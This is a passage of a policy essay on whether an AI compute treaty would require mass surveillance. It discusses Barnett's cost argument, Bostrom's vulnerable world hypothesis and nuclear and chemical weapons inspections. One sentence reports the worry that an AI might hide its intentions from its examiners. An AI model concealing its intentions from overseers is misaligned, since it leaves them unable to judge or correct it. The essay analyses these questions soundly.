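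This amendment was easy because no government had adopted the draft. In a working treaty, the United States and China would have had to agree on the change, and officials would have had to find the newly covered clusters. Peter Barnett writes that if the memory limit proved insufficient, governments could lower the maximum size of an unregistered cluster, ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of traffic, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Checking traffic would also affect the providers' other customers, most of whom don't own AI chips.

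### Matthew Barnett's argument from falling costs

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued against an indefinite pause on AI. He thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, an amount of compute that then cost around $1 million. Better hardware and algorithms would keep lowering the cost, and any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. He concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a "global police state". He called this conclusion uncertain and said he would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

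The figure of 10^24 FLOP comes from Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second, added up over 30 years. One H100 at full speed is slightly slower than that. This is a fair argument that such training is possible, but it doesn't show when, and a brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped over a very long time. By mid-2025, dozens of models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but none could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work, which was his standard. Today's methods are evidently much less efficient than the brain, but nobody knows by how much.

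The MIRI draft's limit on training is also 10^24 FLOP. If he is right about how much compute training will eventually need, that limit would one day permit human-level AI unless governments lowered it or the research ban held.

His price was about right. At full speed, the run would take about 280,000 H100-hours, or $840,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. At realistic speeds it would cost perhaps a few million dollars, which many organisations could afford. Under a treaty, however, registration would be a bigger obstacle than money. A million dollars buys about 32 H100s, which is twice the number that triggers registration, and they would need a year of continuous work to finish the run.

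His claim about hardware is weaker. He noted that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000 per cent might cause only a decade's delay. This assumes that chips keep improving during the ban. A treaty that controlled the few advanced chip factories could stop much of that improvement as well as the sales.

His argument was stronger about algorithms, which he thought people improve mostly through small-scale work and shared ideas. To stop that, he expected governments would need worldwide monitoring and police who suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech. The MIRI draft partly supports him, since it would ban some teaching and publishing. But it would have officials monitor thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, rather than everyone, as a police state does. That difference depends on useful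 research staying within a small, identifiable group.

He also compared a country that broke the pause to a tax haven, which profits by undercutting everyone else. A small state can become a tax haven by doing little more than changing its laws, but an AI project needs chips that only a few firms can make. The comparison fits better as the compute requirement falls. It also assumes that leaders see advanced AI as a prize. A leader who expected it to kill everyone would have much less reason to cheat, though leaders may well disagree about that.

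The last step of the argument, from failing enforcement to a police state, is the weakest, because governments could respond to cheaper training by giving up on enforcement. Matthew Barnett allowed for this, saying that his argument could show either that a long pause is infeasible or that it would be very harmful. We cannot tell which to expect from falling training costs alone.

### If the replies fail

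A system that is dangerous in itself stays dangerous after others overtake it, and the compute needed to reproduce it keeps falling. Supporters of a pause can answer that the most dangerous systems will keep needing large clusters. Some evidence supports this, since Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains they studied to more compute and data, and 5 to 40 per cent to better algorithms. But that evidence concerns which systems come first and doesn't show how much compute it takes to reproduce them later. Peter Barnett thinks that if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to reproduce a dangerous system, control through compute would probably become infeasible, and governments would be left with watching people or hoping that defences had improved.

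Controls on chip production would stop the number of chips from growing and their price from falling, but they would not change g, which measures better methods and data. Using Matthew Barnett's figures, hardware becomes three to six times cheaper over five years, while at g = 3 the compute requirement falls 243-fold, so freezing the hardware removes the smaller part of the decline in cost. The controls would help more by keeping new chips out of unregistered hands. If they failed, because a state left the agreement or built its own factories, the number of untracked chips would rise while the threshold fell, and searching once for the old stock would no longer be enough.

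The most direct argument for limited surveillance is that a pause need only last until researchers know how to build AI safely. On the lower estimates of g, a pause of a year or two might end before the registration rule had to change. But nobody can promise when a pause would end. Matthew Barnett doubted that developers could prove a system safe even within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions from its examiners. Some pauses also continue after they are no longer needed.

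*AI breakout time* proposes planning for this uncertainty by basing the limit on how long a skilled team would need to reach a dangerous capability, instead of on a fixed amount of compute. Under the formula, the limit then depends heavily on g. If the capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and governments want two years before a permitted run could reach it, they can allow runs of about 10^25 FLOP at g = 3, but only about 3 × 10^22 at g = 60. The first limit affects a handful of companies, while the second is close to the size at which the MIRI draft requires a permit. Governments would have to choose between them without knowing which g is right.

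If the safety work took longer than planned, governments would have to decide every few years whether to lower the limit on training compute again, which would subject more people to it. If they stopped enforcing the limit instead, developers who had obeyed it would have to compete with any who had not.

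## The argument that dangerous technology requires universal surveillance

A government that kept lowering its compute limit as training got cheaper might eventually have to watch private individuals. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how a civilisation could survive a technology that let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He concluded that it would need to be able to monitor everyone, in every country, in real time. He wrote mainly about weapons and mentioned AI as a danger only briefly, so applying his argument to compute takes some care.

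### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Humanity seems not to have drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy.

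His main example, "easy nukes", is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stay quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out.

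Secrecy fails here because too many people know the secret. If 500 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that nobody does is under 1 per cent.

In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments would confiscate glass and batteries, execute people on the spot for possessing them, pay informers and raid homes. In the pessimistic scenario, law and order would collapse and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody was left who could assemble a bomb.

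### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is his name for the present world order, which has three relevant features:

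1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
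3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and as a share of population it is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government.

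He sorts vulnerabilities into four types, which need different remedies.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups with destructive motives can cause it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive | Global governance |
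| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | People go ahead in good faith and turn out to be wrong about the risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution beforehand |

Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could release something that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, since one success would be enough to end it.

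The boundary between an accident and a race can also be unclear. Before the first nuclear test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because the designers had misjudged how one isotope of lithium would behave. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He classes that as Type-2a, because the rivalry would have pushed them into a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

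### Why he rejects milder measures

Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police much more effectively, or govern globally. He thinks the first two can help but are not enough on their own.

Halting all invention is unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks success would itself be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This can buy time, but it fails if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

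Changing people's motives does surprisingly little to reduce the risk from a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these possibilities as roughly equally likely. They span nearly four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the original number was enough to cause it but less than twice what was needed. That factor of two is 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 8 per cent of the span.

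He does think a modest change in people's values could have useful indirect effects, since kinder people might cooperate more readily, and he cites work on moral enhancement by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. Better intentions would also matter more in a Type-2a case, where a change of attitude in two or three governments might be enough.

More specific measures have gaps too. Censorship delays the spread of an idea, but somebody else can discover it independently. Controls on materials work for uranium but would be useless against a weapon made from glass and batteries, which are everywhere. The threat of punishment stops most people, but not those willing to die. Greater caution by one laboratory or government does little if the others carry on.

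That leaves policing and global governance. Neither would be enough alone, since policing would not stop two states from attacking each other and global governance would not stop a lone attacker whom no state could see. Bostrom thinks the two together would make most vulnerabilities survivable and allow research to continue.

If one attacker were enough to kill billions, a single uncooperative country could undo the protection. He writes that a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would resemble a failed state sheltering pirates and terrorists, however well it was governed otherwise.

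### The High-tech Panopticon and its cost

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends out encrypted video and sound, which AI programs use to classify the wearer's activities and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

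He writes that if the cost fell to around $140 a person each year, the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly save money overall by preventing so much ordinary crime. The $140 is a target, and he does not estimate what the system would cost to build or run.

The sum works only if world GDP is above $14,000 a person, and he doesn't say how he measured it. The condition is easier to meet at purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives a higher world total than market exchange rates. Market rates are the fairer test for the system's cameras, chips and data storage, which trade at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is more suitable for officers' wages, which vary from country to country.

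At $140 a person, the Panopticon would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States spent $9.3 trillion, in 2018 dollars, on nuclear arms during the Cold War. The Panopticon would cost that much in a little over eight years. In a country with a GDP of $1,400 a person, the tags would cost 10 per cent of GDP, so richer countries would presumably have to pay for them.

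The number of officers needed would depend on how often the AI raised false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer needed five minutes to check each alarm, about 230,000 officers working eight hours a day could check them all. If it flagged each person once a day, more than 80 million officers would be needed. At $14,000 each, their wages alone would use up the whole budget.

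### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The chance that it is true is a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that reason strengthens roughly in proportion to the chance. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it.

He lists several downsides, though he says he will write "almost nothing" about them because they are already well known. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, a majority could impose its views on everyone else, and people who felt permanently on record might stop saying anything provocative. A bad world government might also never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He does not estimate how likely these dangers are or weigh them against the disasters that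 surveillance would prevent.

He does argue that waiting is risky, because a Panopticon would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He accepts that this could lead to what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to switch the system on. But he suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis.

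In the meantime he recommends narrower steps, such as tracking key equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain biology laboratories and improving whistleblower schemes. These steps look much more like the chip registers and interviews in the MIRI draft than like the Panopticon.

### The premises and the objections to them

The case for building the Panopticon needs five premises:

1. If invention continues, somebody will find a technology that could devastate civilisation.
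2. Somebody will then use it, unless a government stops them.
3. Milder measures will not stop them reliably.
4. Universal surveillance and strong global governance will.
5. The protection is worth the loss of liberty and the risk of abuse.

Bostrom defends the third and fourth, gives reasons to take the first two seriously, and leaves the last one open.

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts the first premise with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. Nielsen, a scientist, long believed something like this but now doubts it. He points out that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because they concern every technology that could ever exist. Whether a technology is devastating also depends on its surroundings.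 Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade.

Nielsen grants that our survival so far is reasonable evidence that the world is safe from anything that could happen by accident, since billions of years would have given it a chance to happen. But people who understand physics or chemistry can deliberately create arrangements of matter that nature never tried. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, where fire is practically unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect that a spark and a little oxygen could burn the surface of their world until their chemistry had advanced a long way, and by then the fire would be easy to start. He hasn't done the detailed calculations for this planet, but it is a plausible example of how a danger could go unnoticed.

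Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that technology does not develop like random draws from an urn. Engineers build each technology out of neighbouring ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities in advance, identify the black balls and avoid developing them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can know which parts are likely to fail without knowing every part. He presents the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that drawing it would be very hard. It would probably work best for technologies close to existing ones. On Nielsen's planet, it would have missed the dangerous technology. A good map would also help attackers, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can increase them by producing dangerous information.

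Another reply is that invention also produces defences, so faster progress might shorten the dangerous period between a weapon and the defence against it. If a defence would normally arrive ten years after the weapon, doubling the pace of research cuts the gap to five. That helps if civilisation can survive those five years, but in the easy nukes case it probably couldn't. Faster progress would also bring the weapon sooner.

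The second premise depends on how many people want mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million wants it and that no punishment would deter them, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Critics can reply that most violent groups want something short of the end of civilisation, so governments can bargain with them or remove their motives, and that the few who want destruction for its own sake have mostly been incompetent. That reply is somewhat reassuring while mass destruction remains difficult, but much less so if incompetent people could use the technology. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

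Ćirković adds that the group is not a fixed size, because he thinks totalitarianism creates such people. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, loses all faith in humanity and invites aliens to invade. Surveillance that drifted towards totalitarianism could therefore produce more of the people it was meant to catch. He supports this hypothesis mainly with fiction and older scholarship on totalitarian movements, and does not measure the size of the effect. By Bostrom's reckoning, the effect would have to be large to matter much, because doubling or halving the number of attackers would change the risk only slightly.

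The third premise is hard to prove, because nobody can rule out a measure that nobody has thought of. Nielsen suspects there are other solutions but says he does not yet know which is most promising. The easy nukes example also favours Bostrom's argument, because he chose ingredients that no government could remove. Many real dangers need scarce equipment, and governments could deal with those by controlling the equipment.

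A global governing body with the power to prevent a catastrophe might not use that power well. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the solution to a dangerous rivalry trivial, because the governing body would simply forbid states from using the weapon. This assumes that the body is wise, and he concedes in a footnote that leaders with strong surveillance powers might be more prone to foolish decisions than present leaders. He also suggests that the body might keep its own nuclear weapons to deter cheats, in which case the danger would move from rival states to the governing body.

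On the fifth premise, Nielsen thinks people should be very reluctant to accept Bostrom's regime, but also that they dismiss surveillance too quickly. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals with the enormous amount they know about them. He wonders whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing as much freedom as people have today. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate, and showing officials only what they need. Neither offers a working design. Without one, the fifth premise depends on how likely abuse is and whether people could reverse it, which is more a political question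 than a technical one.

### What kind of vulnerability compute is

At present, training a frontier model looks like a Type-2a problem. It takes thousands of chips running for months, which is beyond individuals and small groups, and the few states and large companies that can do it have strong reasons to press on. Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence in these terms. A leading developer might face the same dilemma as the Manhattan Project, having to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to a rival willing to take bigger risks.

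Bostrom's remedy for this type is cooperation between states, and he thinks it "less clear" how domestic surveillance could help. It might make arms treaties easier to verify. But governments that control their populations more tightly have also been able to fight bloodier wars, through conscription, taxes and propaganda, and he thinks it equally plausible that more surveillance at home would make matters worse. So for now, anyone who cites the vulnerable world hypothesis to support a halt on AI is citing an argument for inspections between governments. Those inspections could still be very intrusive, since Bostrom would allow whatever level is needed to guarantee that nobody rebuilds a banned weapon. But they would cover data centres and laboratories, and would not require watching everybody.

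If developers and governments believed that a dangerous model was safe, the problem would be closer to Type-0. Neither perfect coordination nor surveillance would stop the training run, because nobody would be trying to prevent it. Developers and governments would need better evidence about the risk.

Compute would become an easy nukes case only if all of the following were true:

- Some AI model could devastate civilisation, whether in the hands of a malicious user or because nobody could control it.
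- A person or small group could train that model cheaply, or run a copy that somebody else had trained.
- The hardware was already so widespread that governments could not collect it or wait for it to wear out.
- The methods were public, or easy enough to rediscover that a ban on research would not contain them.
- Defences, including other AI systems, could not limit the damage.

The second and third conditions matter most for surveillance. Governments could restrict data-centre chips in a way that they could never restrict glass and the other ingredients of Bostrom's imaginary bomb, which are in every home. AI would be much more like the bomb if consumer graphics cards were enough for a dangerous system. It is uncertain whether falling training costs will ever make that possible, but a leaked model could bring the same danger sooner.

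People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have reason to worry well before anyone can train it on a home computer. By Bostrom's rule, the more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use before it counts as a Type-1 vulnerability. If a team with sixteen H100s and a year could end civilisation, the case would resemble his example of a five-person team and might already qualify. Even then, universal surveillance would not follow, because a government could try to find the owners of such equipment without monitoring everyone who lacks it. A more dangerous model would require more reliable monitoring, but the number of people monitored would depend on how many could get the hardware.

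Few people want to blow up a city, but many ordinary people would like a very powerful AI, and some would not believe the warnings. Far more than one person in a million could therefore be tempted to train a forbidden model. But unlike the apocalyptic residual, people who want money or prestige can usually be deterred by fines and prison. Ordinary law enforcement might stop nearly all of them, which would be enough if the harm came from many small violations, but not if one model could kill everybody.

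Even then, the Panopticon would be poorly suited to catching dangerous training runs. Bostrom says the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how visible it is and whether the police can tell it from innocent behaviour. A training run on modest hardware would probably take months, which would help the police. But a camera around someone's neck would capture little that identified the run, and most people using similar computers would be doing something harmless. To catch such runs, a state would need to know what programs people's machines were running. That would be cheaper than filming everyone, but it would expose nearly everything people do on a computer.

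Bostrom's argument for building the surveillance system in advance is weaker for compute than for biology. He worries about a result that people could misuse within a week or so of its publication. Training costs fall over years, and researchers measure them, so governments would probably get some warning before individuals could afford to train a dangerous model. A sudden improvement in training methods could shorten that warning. So could a successful halt, because researchers estimate the fall in costs by comparing new models with old ones, and a halt would leave few new models to compare.

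## What nuclear and chemical weapons inspections show

Supporters of limits on compute often say that controlling chips need not be more totalitarian than controlling the manufacture of nuclear weapons, which governments have done for half a century. Critics reply that AI is much harder to monitor than uranium. Inspectors have enforced weapons treaties for long enough to test both claims.

### What nuclear inspectors count

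Nearly every state has promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, never to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. Its inspections, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. Each state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors check these accounts by measuring samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. They count material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

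According to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2024*, the agency had 240,530 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards that year, at 1,388 sites. Inspectors carried out 3,155 checks and spent 14,777 days in the field, an average of about two checks and eleven days per site. Between visits, the agency used cameras at 231 facilities and instruments that sent data automatically from 167. Inspectors carried out slightly fewer checks in 2025, nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

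Inspecting nuclear sites takes surprisingly few people. According to the IAEA, its safeguards department had 848 staff in 2023 and a budget of about €190 million, including voluntary contributions. About 275 of its staff are inspectors who regularly travel to sites, according to an IAEA bulletin. The budget works out at about €139,000 per site, so an agency of similar size could plausibly inspect all the largest data centres.

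Even this modest system is short of money. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) reports that the United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget and have both been paying late. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. The United States and China would also lead the coalition in the MIRI draft.

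The IAEA has also never had to police the strongest states the way a compute treaty would. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only selected facilities to its inspectors. American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile factories under a 1987 treaty, which shows that great powers can accept intrusive checks. But those checks covered a few military sites and no civilian industry.

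### The weapons programme that inspectors missed

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked material that states had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and elsewhere. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

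This failure and doubts about North Korea's declarations led to the Additional Protocol (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). A state that accepts the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, and inspectors can take samples at places it has not declared, usually with 24 hours' notice. By the end of 2024, 143 states had accepted it.

The protocol allows the agency to draw broader conclusions, but reaching them takes a long time. In 2024, 137 states had both the protocol and full safeguards. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, which implies that it had found no sign of a hidden programme. In another 61, it was still checking for undeclared material and could vouch only for what the states had declared.

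Allison and Herzog count four clear cases of secret nuclear programmes uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Routine inspections did not expose the first three. A war led to the discovery of Iraq's programme, an exile group revealed the Iranian sites in 2002, and Israeli intelligence found the Syrian reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors have been more useful once they knew where to look. In Iran, they found particles of processed uranium at two undeclared locations. Covert data centres would probably be found the same way, with informants or spies raising suspicions and inspectors confirming them.

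Nobody knows how likely a secret nuclear programme is to go undetected. In a simple model, Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting one, or an average of half a programme per decade. The chance of detection in the model depends on the gap between two scores, one for technologies that help states conceal a programme and one for technologies that help others find it.

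If both kinds of technology keep improving at recent rates, the model's estimated chance that at least one programme goes undetected within ten years is 16 per cent. The chance rises to 33 per cent if AI makes concealment much easier, and to 76 per cent if weak detection also tempts more states to try. Large early investments in detection would cut the 16 per cent almost to zero but barely change the 33 per cent. Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic, not a prediction. They chose the scores themselves, so the percentages are better evidence of what drives the risk than of how large it is.

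Even a 16 per cent chance of failure per decade may be tolerable for nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, yet most people consider the treaty a success because many more could have built them. Scher and colleagues want a regime that never fails, and no weapons treaty has met that standard.

### When a state stops cooperating

Inspectors also depend on the consent of the states they inspect. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In February 2026, Iran replied that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026).

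By September the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. Grossi said it had done no checks on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. An EU statement noted the agency could not draw any conclusion in 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. A government deciding whether to declare its data centres might also consider that declaring a site does not protect it from being bombed.

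### The inspections nobody has asked for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members an unusually strong right of inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and that state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, can stop the inspection. The MIRI draft would instead require its own council to approve each inspection unanimously.

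No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and there are several likely reasons:

- A request is a public accusation, and the accused could respond with a request of its own.
- The evidence often comes from spies, whom the accuser might expose by explaining its suspicions.
- The accused has more than four days after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, and it can cover sensitive equipment. If they found nothing, it would look innocent.
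- Governments have less confrontational options. When Britain accused Russia of the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the OPCW to identify the poison and did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory.

Syria is evidence against the idea that states have obeyed because they know an inspection is possible. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Other members strongly suspected that Syria had kept some of its weapons, but none requested a challenge inspection. The United States has also weakened the right to these inspections by passing a law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

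The record of chemical weapons inspections is discouraging for a compute treaty that relies on inspectors being able to enter suspicious buildings. Supporters can reply that governments afraid of extinction would be less hesitant. That record cannot show whether this is true, because a violation of the chemical weapons treaty would not threaten everybody.

### The test ban that left out underground tests

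Disagreement over verification also limited the scope of the first nuclear test ban. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. It asked for seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not technical findings. Inspections were also an opportunity for espionage.

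In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many on-site inspections a ban on all nuclear tests should allow each year. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have needed intrusive access. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

A compute treaty could end in a similar compromise, with governments limiting only the training runs at sites large enough for satellites to find. The 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the open air and the fallout from them, so a partial agreement can be worth having. It would not be worth having for people who need a ban that never fails.

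Better monitoring did not settle the argument either. Opponents of a complete test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says the effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions, and each side could emphasise the ones that suited it. He expects the same dispute over compute thresholds, with some people presenting every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement cannot be verified.

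An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted. Researchers could begin similar work on data centres before governments agree on any limit on compute. The treaty has still not entered into force, though, because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

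### How an inspectorate became a cover for spying

After the Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed staff, equipment and intelligence from governments, especially the United States. When Iraq concealed its weapons, inspectors began eavesdropping on the security units hiding them.

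In January 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used these operations for its own spying. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but described it as a by-product of the search for weapons. The officials denied working with UNSCOM to eavesdrop as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

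A day later, Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that for nearly three years the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam's innermost security forces, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned from UNSCOM the previous August, told the Boston Globe that Washington had taken over the eavesdropping and was no longer sharing the results. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied having let Washington take over.

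The most serious allegation came in March, when Gellman (1999), citing government employees and classified documents, reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years to spy on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that this operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's job of finding forbidden weapons. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said everything it did was to support UNSCOM. He would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

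Vest and Madsen (1999) argue that the revelations "ultimately killed UNSCOM", and that the Americans wanted the information for future bombing. Arms Control Today was more cautious at the time, writing that the January reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM was already in serious trouble. Its inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq had refused to let them back. The scandal probably destroyed its chance of returning. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments, but weapons inspectors did not resume their search until November 2002.

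The UNSCOM affair is strong evidence for critics who worry that someone could capture a monitoring regime. One powerful member used the inspectorate for its own purposes without controlling all of it, and UNSCOM's leaders may not have known. American and Chinese inspectors under the MIRI draft would face the same temptation, though each government would be on guard against the other. The people spied on in Iraq were soldiers and security officials, so the affair is little evidence of whether a government could turn such a regime against its own citizens.

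### Chips compared with uranium

The table compares the two things that inspectors would have to control. The figures for data centres are Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signs | Particles that swabs can pick up years later | Heat and electricity use, while the chips run |
| Sites to inspect | 1,388 in 2024 | 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts; about 1,300 to 30,000 above 1 megawatt |
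| Permitted and forbidden uses | Need different grades of material | Need the same chips, with different code and data |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls severalfold each year |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | Perhaps five years |

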